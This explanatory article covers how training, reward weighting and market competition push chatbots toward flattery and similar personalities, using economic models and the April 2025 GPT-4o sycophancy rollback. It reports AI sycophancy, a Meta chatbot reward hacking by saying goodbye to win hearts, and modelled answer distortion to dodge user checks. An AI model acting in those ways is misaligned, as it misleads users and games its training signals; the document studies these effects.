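# Competitive pressure and the convergence of chatbot personalities across AI companies

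## How a chatbot gets its personality and how its maker earns money

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which have learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Several companies now offer chatbots that do much the same work, so they also compete on how their chatbots talk. Here, "personality" means the consistent way a chatbot talks, such as how warm, blunt or funny it is and how readily it disagrees, without implying anything about an inner life.

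Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is about to quit her job and put her savings into a café that will serve only soup, and asks what it thinks. A flattering answer calls the idea brilliant, praises her courage and offers to draft the resignation letter. A blunt one warns that she will probably lose the money, because she will still owe full rent every summer when demand for soup drops. A neutral one lists what the café would need to survive its first year and asks for her figures. A current model can produce any of these answers, but products differ in which one they give when the user hasn't asked for a particular style.

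People often argue that competition makes chatbots both more flattering and more alike. This argument combines three claims: that users reward flattery, that competition increases it, and that companies copy one another. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a monopolist might flatter its users to keep them coming back, and rivals might copy each other's bluntness.

Staff choose the training examples, the scoring and the release date, but they don't write the replies that the café owner reads. The trained model generates those, sometimes with results that nobody wanted. *Personality and Persuasion*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, traces model personalities to a mixture of conscious engineering and accident. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT‑4o model because users in a trial liked it, although some expert testers thought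 it felt slightly off. Within days OpenAI began withdrawing the update as too eager to please, according to the company's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### The stages that set a personality

Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it is good at predicting the next word or word fragment. At this point it has no settled manner. It matches the tone of the text it is given, continuing an angry letter angrily and a fan letter with gushing praise. It may well treat the café owner's message as the start of a forum thread and add opinions from three more strangers.

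Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. If those examples tend to open with a compliment, the model's answers will too. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt several times, a scoring system rates the answers, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI says these scores, called reward signals, are meant to capture qualities including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules, and whether users like the answer.

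The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the total score is a weighted sum of two signals, "users like it" and "it is correct". The flattering reply about the café gets 0.9 for liking and 0.5 for correctness, while the blunt reply gets 0.4 and 0.8. If liking counts for 30% of the total, the blunt reply wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If it counts for 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. A company can therefore end up favouring flattery without deciding to, because someone changed a weight, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

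Companies repeat post-training often. In the year after GPT‑4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it that focused on personality and helpfulness, each combining many small adjustments. A company can therefore revise a chatbot's personality every few months under the same product name.

The staff's aims may be set out in a behaviour document, which describes how a company wants its models to act. OpenAI published the first version of its document, the Model Spec, in 2024. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes mainly for human readers and usually describes behaviour somewhere between the present and three months ahead.

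The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. A few hard rules bind everyone. Defaults rank below these rules and apply until a user or developer asks for something else. Tone and style can change in response to hints, but truthfulness and objectivity are supposed to change only on explicit instruction. So the assistant may pick up the café owner's cheerful tone unasked, but it should not drop its doubts about the rent just because she sounds excited.

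A behaviour document describes how a developer intends its models to behave, but models depart from it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps: training lags behind the text, training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and a model may apply a lesson to new situations in ways its developers did not intend. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the document. OpenAI says that newer models comply more, but that a little of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written later.

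One commitment in OpenAI's Model Spec is directly relevant to competition. The company commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders can compare a single answer with the Spec, but they cannot check this commitment in the same way, because it concerns what OpenAI rewards in training and they see only the results.

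After training, a company can still change an assistant's manner without changing the model by editing the system prompt, a block of text placed before every conversation and normally hidden from the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that a new system prompt made GPT‑5.2 Instant more conversational by default in January 2026. Editing the prompt is also a faster way to fix a problem than replacing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night, while restoring the earlier model took about a day.

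Users make the last adjustments to a chatbot's personality. ChatGPT's settings let them pick a base style and adjust warmth and the use of emoji. Custom instructions alter the replies further, as does memory, which carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI offers these choices because one default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, as the company conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update. The same model can now behave quite differently for two people. Most comparisons of rival assistants reasonably look at the defaults, but they therefore miss the effects of settings and memory.

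### Sycophancy, warmth and engagement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Flattery is the form that consists of praise, but other forms can sound quite different. OpenAI said its April 2025 update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. An assistant is also sycophantic if it tells a furious man that he is right to be furious when he isn't.

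Warmth and politeness concern how an assistant speaks, and one rough way to tell them from sycophancy is to keep the facts fixed and change what the user hopes to hear. If the café owner and her sceptical brother submit the same accounts, a sycophantic assistant will give each an assessment that leans their way, while one that is only warm will give both the same assessment in a kind voice. OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant should follow norms of politeness but not tell white lies, comforting falsehoods that go against the user's interest. The distinction is harder to draw in practice, because a friendly phrase such as "great question" is also a claim, and because some plans deserve praise.

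Engagement measures how often and how long people use a product, so it describes users' behaviour rather than the chatbot's answers. Sycophancy might raise it, but so might good answers or a habit of ending each reply with a hook. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT‑5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite another message without flattering the user. An excellent answer can also lower engagement that day by solving the problem in one reply.

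### How companies measure what users like

The standard tool is the A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares what the groups do. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the versions themselves. OpenAI runs small tests of this kind before releasing a model and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. A test covers only what the company records while it runs, so the flattered café owner would count as a satisfied user in a June trial even if she went bankrupt the following February.

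Active users are the people who used a product at least once in a given day, week or month, and their number depends heavily on what counts as use. A few weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026, more than 3 million people a week typed at least one prompt and more than 4 million used it in any way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

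Retention is the share of users who are still active a set time after they start. To measure it properly, a company might take everyone who started in the first week of September and count how many are still active thirty days later. Companies also quote looser figures. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day. That is a daily share of everyone who ever signed up, most of them recently. He added that retention among the earliest adopters seemed to improve the longer they used it, but almost any product would show this pattern because the people who dislike it leave first.

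Pairwise comparison asks a more direct question. One person sees two answers to the same message and picks the better. With many models and many votes, the results need a common scale, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the predicted chance that A's answer wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

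The predicted chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two ratings. With equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. If A is 100 points ahead, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 0.64, so A wins about 64% of comparisons. A 10-point lead, which can separate neighbours on a leaderboard, means winning about 51%. In the original chess method, each result moves points from the loser to the winner, and an upset moves more of them. The calculation uses only who won, so a rating doesn't show whether a chatbot won by being right or by being charming.

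### The competitors and their income

Among chatbots with recent figures, ChatGPT has the largest audience. In early December 2026, it had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The paying total had grown by roughly 70% since February, assuming that OpenAI counted business users the same way both times. OpenAI announced 50 million subscribers in February, but that number left out business customers. A Chinese news item from DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, gives more than 9 million paying business users for that month.

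OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still just short in late July 2026, The Information reported. A Korean article, 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, attributed the slowdown to Google and Anthropic. If so, the effect did not last, since ChatGPT added about 200 million weekly users in the four months that followed.

The chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app has a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) specifies that these are monthly users. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion is a weekly count, which leaves out most people who open the app only once a month, so its lead over Gemini is wider than the two totals suggest.

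Meta has Meta AI, the assistant inside its social apps, and the newer Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up by late October. Meta's main advantage is that 3.64 billion people use its apps every day, and it can offer an assistant to all of them.

Anthropic's Claude, Elon Musk's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot compete for the same general user. So do Chinese assistants such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI instead sell conversation with a persona, a character that a company or user has deliberately designed. One Useful Thing observes that the makers of companion apps have always had a strong financial reason to keep people using the apps for hours a day, and that the makers of general assistants did not share it to the same degree.

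Chatbot makers earn money from monthly subscriptions, from businesses and developers who pay for access to the models, from advertising, and lately from a share of what people buy through an assistant. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people, take a cut of their purchases and charge the heaviest users, according to a Ukrainian report, Сизов (2026), *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Roughly one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays.

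## Economic models of rivalry over personality

Most people pay nothing for their chatbot, so companies can't win them over by cutting prices, but they can offer a personality that people like better. Economists have studied this kind of competition for almost a century, mainly among shops and newspapers. Their models show which conditions would lead rivals to flatter users, become alike, or serve users well, though they can't show how much any real chatbot flatters.

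### Two assistants on a line

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) places two sellers on a line with customers all along it. The usual example is a pair of ice-cream vendors on a beach, as in the short guide *Hotelling's Law*. For chatbots, the line can run from 0 (blunt) to 1 (flattering). Users are spread evenly along it, each at the manner they like best, and each picks the nearer of two free assistants. Both companies want as many users as possible.

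Suppose assistant A starts at 0.2 and assistant B at 0.7. The halfway point between them is 0.45, so A gets the 45% of users below it and B gets the other 55%. If A moves to 0.69, the halfway point shifts to 0.695 and A gets 69.5%. B can then move to 0.68 and get 68.5%. Each company keeps moving its assistant just past the other, to the side with more users, until both are at 0.5 and split the users equally. Neither can then gain by moving. If A moved to 0.4, for example, its share would fall to 45%.

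The two assistants end up identical although neither company copied the other's model or training data, so similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. This convergence also leaves users worse off. With both assistants at 0.5, the average user is 0.25 away from the manner she prefers. If one were at 0.25 and the other at 0.75, the average distance would be half that, and each company would still have half the users.

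Both companies choose the manner that the median user prefers, whether that is blunt or flattering. The median user has as many users on the blunter side as on the more flattering side. If half of all users preferred a manner below 0.2, both companies would choose 0.2, and their assistants would be rather blunt.

Hotelling's own sellers also set prices, and he thought they would still cluster. Fifty years later, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that his argument was invalid. When two sellers stand close together, either can win nearly all the customers with a tiny price cut, the rival responds with another cut, and no pair of prices is stable. If customers' dislike of a mismatch grows with the square of the distance, stable prices exist and the sellers move to opposite ends of the line.

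An example with 100 subscribers shows why. Suppose a mismatch costs a subscriber the equivalent of $20 a month times the distance squared, and serving her costs the company nothing. With the assistants at 0 and 1, each company charges $20, has 50 subscribers and earns $1,000. If the company with the blunt assistant moves it to 0.25, it attracts about 54 subscribers. But the assistants are now more alike, so the companies compete harder on price. Its price falls to $16.25, and its income drops to about $880.

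Free and paid tiers may therefore favour different personalities. A company that earns money from the size of its free audience, for instance through advertising, has reason to move towards the middle, whereas one that sells subscriptions has reason to be distinctive, because a subscriber who loves its assistant's dry humour won't leave to save two dollars. Many companies do both with the same model, and they can reconcile the two by offering a default personality near the middle and more distinctive optional personas.

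The outcome also depends on the number of companies. If three free assistants are all at 0.5, each has a third of the users, and any one of them can get nearly half by moving to 0.49. If they spread out instead, the outer two gain users by moving toward the middle one, until the middle one has so few left that it moves to the outside. No arrangement of three is therefore stable, but four can settle in pairs, two at 0.25 and two at 0.75. Since more than four companies now compete for the general user, Hotelling's line gives little reason to expect a single shared personality, though it might produce a few clusters.

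### The flattery game

In Hotelling's line model, a preference for flattery is just a matter of taste, like a preference for strong coffee. Critics of chatbots worry about flattery that attracts people and then harms them. A small game with invented numbers models this better.

Two companies share 100 users equally. If one flatters while the other stays candid, the flatterer takes 10 users from its rival. A company that flatters also loses trust equivalent to c users, because some people eventually notice that the praise was worthless. With c = 4, the payoffs are as follows, with company A's first in each pair.

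| | B is candid | B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| **A is candid** | 50, 50 | 40, 56 |
| **A flatters** | 56, 40 | 46, 46 |

If B is candid, A gets 56 by flattering and 50 by staying candid. If B flatters, A gets 46 by flattering and 40 by staying candid. A does better by flattering in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore flatter and get 46 each, although each would get 50 if both stayed candid.

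Flattery changes a company's payoff by 10 − c whatever its rival does, so the result reverses when c exceeds 10. If c is 12, a company that flatters alone gets 48 instead of the 50 it had before. If its rival flatters, it gets 40 by staying candid and 38 by flattering too. Both companies therefore stay candid without any agreement or rule.

A company can easily misjudge c, because an A/B test may end before most of the lost trust appears. If c is actually 12 but the test detects only 3, both companies will flatter and get 38 each. The mistake here comes from the measurement, since flattery would be a bad choice even for a company that cared only about its own results.

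Companies also compete over many periods. When c = 4, each company might stay candid until one of them flatters, after which both flatter permanently. The first to flatter would get 56 instead of 50 for one period, and then 46 instead of 50 in every later period. Staying candid is therefore better for a company that values each period at least 60% as much as the one before. But each company must be able to tell when the other has started to flatter. Anyone can try a rival's chatbot, but it can be hard to tell whether its praise is excessive. A new entrant may also see no reason to hold back.

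To isolate the effect of competition, suppose that one company buys both assistants. It no longer gains anything when users switch between them. With c = 4, the owner gets 100 if both assistants are candid, 96 if one flatters and 92 if both do, so it keeps both candid. In this version of the game, competition causes all of the flattery.

Flattery may also attract people who would otherwise use no chatbot, or make existing users chat more. If this adds the equivalent of 6 users for each flattering assistant, a monopolist flatters whenever c is below 6. Each of two rivals flatters whenever c is below 16, because it gains the extra 6 and also has 10 users to win or defend. Competition therefore matters only when c is between 6 and 16. If c is below 6, any company that maximises use will flatter, so breaking up a monopoly wouldn't prevent it.

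### Newspapers that agree with their readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, compared a monopolist with two competing newspapers. When readers want only facts, nobody slants the news, and competition just makes it cheaper. The authors then gave readers a liking for news that fits what they already believe, together with some dislike of slant. The most profitable report is then a weighted average:

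report = w × reader's belief + (1 − w) × data

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when readers care more about agreement and smaller when they mind slant more. Suppose the data give the soup café a 20% chance of surviving its first year, while its owner believes the chance is 80%. With w = 0.5, the reported chance is 50%.

If all readers hold the same belief, competition between two newspapers pushes the price down to zero, but both slant the news exactly as much as a monopolist would. This differs from the flattery game because the monopolist also profits from pleasing readers, by charging them more for a newspaper they enjoy.

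When readers disagree, competition makes papers more slanted. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. If readers aren't too far apart, a monopolist with one paper aims it at 0 so that everyone will buy it. Two rivals aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond even the most extreme readers, because papers that differ more compete less on price. Subscription assistants moved to opposite ends of Hotelling's line for the same reason. A monopolist with two papers would also vary them to suit different tastes, but would not go beyond its most extreme readers.

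In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant their coverage by leaving facts out. A person who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can therefore learn from each what the other omitted, and ends up better informed than under a monopoly. If both newspapers slant the same way, reading the second helps much less, because both leave out many of the same facts.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, explained slanted news differently. Their readers want the truth but can't tell which sources are good, so they reasonably judge a source partly by whether its reports fit what they already think likely. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of some claim. A good source is always right, a poor one is right 60% of the time, and she thinks her source is equally likely to be either. Assuming it reports honestly, she should raise her estimate that it is good from 50% to about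 59% if it confirms the claim, and lower it to about 31% if it contradicts the claim. A source that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to confirm the claim even when its own evidence suggests otherwise. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that this can leave everyone worse off, including the sources.

This kind of slant shrinks when readers later find out the truth. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a business-school article about the research, lists this feedback as one of the three main influences on bias, along with readers' prior beliefs and competition. Chatbot users get feedback at very different speeds. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, while the café owner may wait a year.

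Competition also reduces bias in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, since an independent rival can expose a false report. It helps less when readers enjoy agreement for its own sake, a limit that Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* also notes. The effect of competition among chatbots therefore depends largely on why users prefer a flattering assistant. Rivals and quick feedback can correct users who mistake agreement for competence, but if users like the agreement itself, a rival can win them by supplying more of it.

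The newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model decide how to slant the news before it arrives, much as a company trains its chatbot before anyone asks a question. But a newspaper prints one edition for everybody, while a chatbot writes a separate answer for each person and can often tell from the wording of a question what that person hopes to hear. The model predicts that when readers all share the same beliefs, competing newspapers slant towards those beliefs. Because a chatbot answers one user at a time, the same prediction applies to every user, and each rival slants towards whatever its user believes.

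Tailored answers also weaken the incentive to take extreme positions. A company doesn't have to pick one side when its assistant can take every side, and a company with a free product doesn't need to differentiate itself to avoid competing on price. Similarly, an assistant with adjustable warmth can occupy many points on Hotelling's line at once, so rivals might end up alike mainly in being adjustable.

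But tailoring makes cross-checking less useful. If the café owner asks two assistants the same hopeful question, both may favour the answer she wants and leave out the summer rent. She might learn more by asking one of them the question the way her sceptical brother would. Unlike Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspapers, a chatbot can invent a reassuring fact as well as omit a worrying one.

### Users who regret the time they spend

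In the flattery game, a company harms itself by watching only short-term numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company can harm its users in the same way even if it cares only about their welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

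They divide the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a considered self, which knows what she wants from the visit. Their subject was feeds of posts and videos, but the items can just as well be a chatbot's replies. After each reply, there is a chance q that the user still has something to gain from another one. Once she has what she came for, an impulse keeps her going with probability p each time, and the authors call this property "moreishness". While she still has something to gain, each reply is worth v to her on average. Her time is worth W per reply if she spends it elsewhere. The expected number of replies T and the expected benefit S are

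T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the useful part of the session and the second covers the part she regrets. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Version of the assistant | q | p | Replies per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More useful follow-ups | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
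| Teasers at the end of replies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Stronger teasers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Stronger still | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only session length would rate the useful follow-ups and the first set of teasers almost equally, even though the follow-ups double the user's benefit and the teasers cut it by 40%. If the company kept strengthening the teasers, engagement would keep rising until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a company can change only moreishness, the version with the most engagement gives the user no net benefit.

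Moreishness isn't always bad, because tempting content may also be more enjoyable. Engagement can also mislead when a company lengthens sessions with replies that are individually worth less, such as when an assistant spreads a one-message answer over six messages. Engagement is a fairly good guide to value when nothing is very moreish and all replies are worth about the same.

The paper suggests checking engagement against a smaller amount of better evidence, such as surveys that ask users how they feel about a session or how much of it they regret. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the product probably offers good content that is also hard to put down.

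This model has no rival company, so competition can't cause the harm, but it could limit it. A good rival would raise W, the value of the user's next-best option. If W rose from 1 to 2 in the example, the longest average session she would accept would fall from 15 replies to 7.5, and the company would have to cut back its teasers or lose her.

### Flattery that avoids a check

In all the explanations so far, companies benefit from a chatbot's agreement because users either enjoy it or take it as a sign of quality. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, found that companies can benefit from flattery even when users do neither.

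In one model, a company advertises how accurate its assistant is on a subject such as mathematics. A user with a question about tax or diet doesn't know whether the assistant is equally accurate there. The company wants her to think so, because otherwise she may leave. She already expects a certain answer, which the assistant can infer from her question. The assistant combines that expectation with its own evidence to form an honest estimate. The company decides in advance, through training, whether the reported answer will match that estimate. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the honest estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away.

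Cheng and Reshidi found that when users never check the answers, a company anxious about its reputation gains by having its assistant exaggerate how far the evidence departs from their expectations, rather than agree with them. Suppose a user expects a diet to have no effect and the evidence points to a loss of 5 kilograms. An assistant with excellent evidence relies on it and says 4.85. One with poor evidence should stay closer to her expectation and say 1.5. Because an answer far from her expectation suggests better evidence, the company with the weaker assistant gains by having it exaggerate. With these numbers, the company's best policy is to multiply the honest estimate by 1.8, which gives 2.7 kilograms.

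If users are equally likely to check any answer, checking reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. The multiplier falls to about 1.19 when they check a quarter of all answers and to about 1.06 when they check every one.

People may, however, accept an answer that matches their expectation and check one that surprises them. A check hurts the weaker assistant even when it is honest, because its estimates tend to land farther from the truth. This makes answers near what the user already thinks more valuable to the company, because they attract fewer checks. In one worked case, the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. Under the best policy, the assistant is then sycophantic for about 85% of its estimates but still exaggerates the most surprising ones.

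This seems to contradict Gentzkow and Shapiro, who found that agreement makes a source look good. The results differ because the models cover different kinds of question, both of which chatbots answer. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a source reports which of two things is true, and a poor source contradicts a sensible expectation more often than a good one because it makes more mistakes. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the assistant gives a number, and better evidence moves that number farther from the user's expectation.

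The model also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It fades where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, since the company has little to hide. It also fades where the assistant knows almost nothing, because its honest answers would all be close to users' expectations and make its ignorance obvious. Cheng and Reshidi cite evidence of variation from Çelebi and colleagues, who found that assistants adopt a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. That fits the model, but it may also be because assistants are more certain of their answers in elementary mathematics.

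If the model is right, a company would still have a reason to flatter even if it removed every reward for agreement from training, and no pattern of checking by users would make honesty its best policy. But the authors assume that the company knows how accurate its assistant is on each topic and can work out the best distortion, which would be hard for a training team. The model also includes only one company. Rivals matter because users can switch to them, but a monopolist that feared users would give up on chatbots altogether would have much the same incentive.

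### When rivalry helps users

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can do almost as well with several biased assistants as with one whose goals match hers exactly, provided that the biases cancel out.

In one example, a doctor consults chatbots made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also gains a little when the doctor prescribes its own drug. If there are two companies and this gain is worth 0.2, the average gain across them is 0.1 whichever drug she prescribes, so it favours neither drug. The average of the companies' interests then matches the doctor's apart from a constant. The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' interests comes within a small error ε of the user's, though no single company's interests have to be that close.

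In one version, the user tries all the assistants and then uses only the one that would serve her best. Collina and colleagues proved that in any equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing its assistant alone, she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly loyal assistant. Suppose that ε is zero and that even the best assistant on offer serves her worse than a perfectly loyal one would. Any company could win her by switching to a perfectly loyal assistant. She strictly prefers the outcome that would follow, and the companies' interests average out to hers, so at least one company must prefer it too. That company would gain by switching, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

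If she consults every assistant before each decision, the guarantee also requires that a perfectly loyal assistant could lead her to the best choice, or at least to a good estimate of how each choice would turn out. The companies must also take account of one another. In the paper's example, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose interests add up exactly to hers. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, she scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 if she had full information.

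The authors tested the condition by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, then under 100 rewordings of it. The best weighted mix of the reworded versions had about 52% less error than the best single version. For films, where the target was people's real average ratings, the reduction was about 75%. The weights matter, because a plain average did worse than the best single version on the films. In small simulated markets of up to six assistants, adding a second assistant usually brought the user a large gain.

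Flattery is a hard case for this argument because the companies may all have the same bias. Suppose every chatbot company gains 0.2 if a user opens her café, because she will keep coming back with questions about menus and tax. Any weighted average of the companies' interests is then still biased towards opening, and she could end up as much as 0.2 worse off than with a loyal assistant. Adding another company would improve this guarantee only if it had a reason to discourage her, so rivals that differ protect users better than rivals that have grown alike.

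Collina and colleagues also assume that companies care about what the user finally does, whichever assistant she picks. That fits a drug company better than a chatbot company, which mostly wants her to pick its own product. They assume that all users have the same interests, and that each user can use the assistants optimally and work out which one serves her best. They acknowledge that real companies may be unable to find the equilibrium. The impulsive user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model may fail to identify the best assistant within a session. Even a careful user would struggle if the benefits of better advice took months to appear.

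## How user feedback trains a model to please

Users' reactions can largely determine how much an assistant flatters, although the economic models treat this as the company's choice. Users rate answers or choose between two of them, and the company turns this data into a reward signal for training. It then runs an A/B test to see whether people like the new version and return to it. If they do, the company releases it and collects ratings of its answers, which starts the loop again.

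### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes running most of this loop on Meta's chatbot. Users of Meta AI could attach a heart to a reply, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. The hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The link may not be causal, since someone who enjoys chatting is likely both to give hearts and to come back.

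Training needs a score for every answer the model generates, but users never see most of those answers. The team therefore trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, on a million past replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts, so Meta could largely predict that change before running an A/B test.

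The team then trained three versions of one model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
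| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but didn't get longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

People tend to give a heart when a conversation ends well, so past replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. As an unintended result, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without providing what the score was supposed to measure. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training a model for approval can therefore make it worse at keeping people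 talking, and a company that wanted longer conversations would have to reward something else.

Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version and said that such friendliness hacks limited how far they could push. Their experiment shows that a modest weight on approval can change a chatbot's personality. Because they measured tone and not sycophancy, it doesn't show that this weight makes the chatbot agree with false claims.

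### The weight at which flattery wins

Changing the weights can reverse which answer about the soup café wins, and with only two signals the tipping point is easy to calculate. Suppose the main signal, which covers qualities such as correctness, scores the candid answer 0.6 higher than the flattering one. User feedback scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If feedback has a share w of the total weight, the flattering answer wins when

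1.0 × w > 0.6 × (1 − w)

The flattering answer is ahead whenever w is above 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. It is ahead by 0.04 when w is 40%, and behind the candid answer by the same amount when w is 35%.

A lead that small can still matter because training repeats the comparison many thousands of times. Meta's model generated four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, so the size of its lead made no difference.

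Feedback needs less weight to favor flattery when the main signal scores the two answers almost equally. If the main signal scores the candid answer only 0.1 higher, the flattering answer scores higher overall once feedback has more than about 9% of the weight. A model could therefore stay accurate in arithmetic, where a wrong answer greatly lowers the score, while flattering people about their poems and business plans.

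### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

When Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, began tracking hourly, daily and monthly use in early 2023, some of his OpenAI colleagues asked why it mattered. He told this to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of an update's success.

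For that month's update to GPT‑4o, engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a vibe check. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

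The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

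Outside the trial, the most vocal users hated the update. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to go back to GG, a version from late March.

Employees told the Times that the teams who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's explanation was more tentative. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

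The café example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal has 70 points of weight and user feedback has 30, so the candid answer leads by 42 to 30. Adding a signal with 10 points of weight that favors the same answers as users do narrows the lead to 42 to 40. Adding a second such signal makes the score 42 to 50, and the flattering answer wins. Either addition alone would have passed a test. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so outsiders can't tell how close earlier versions of GPT‑4o were to the threshold.

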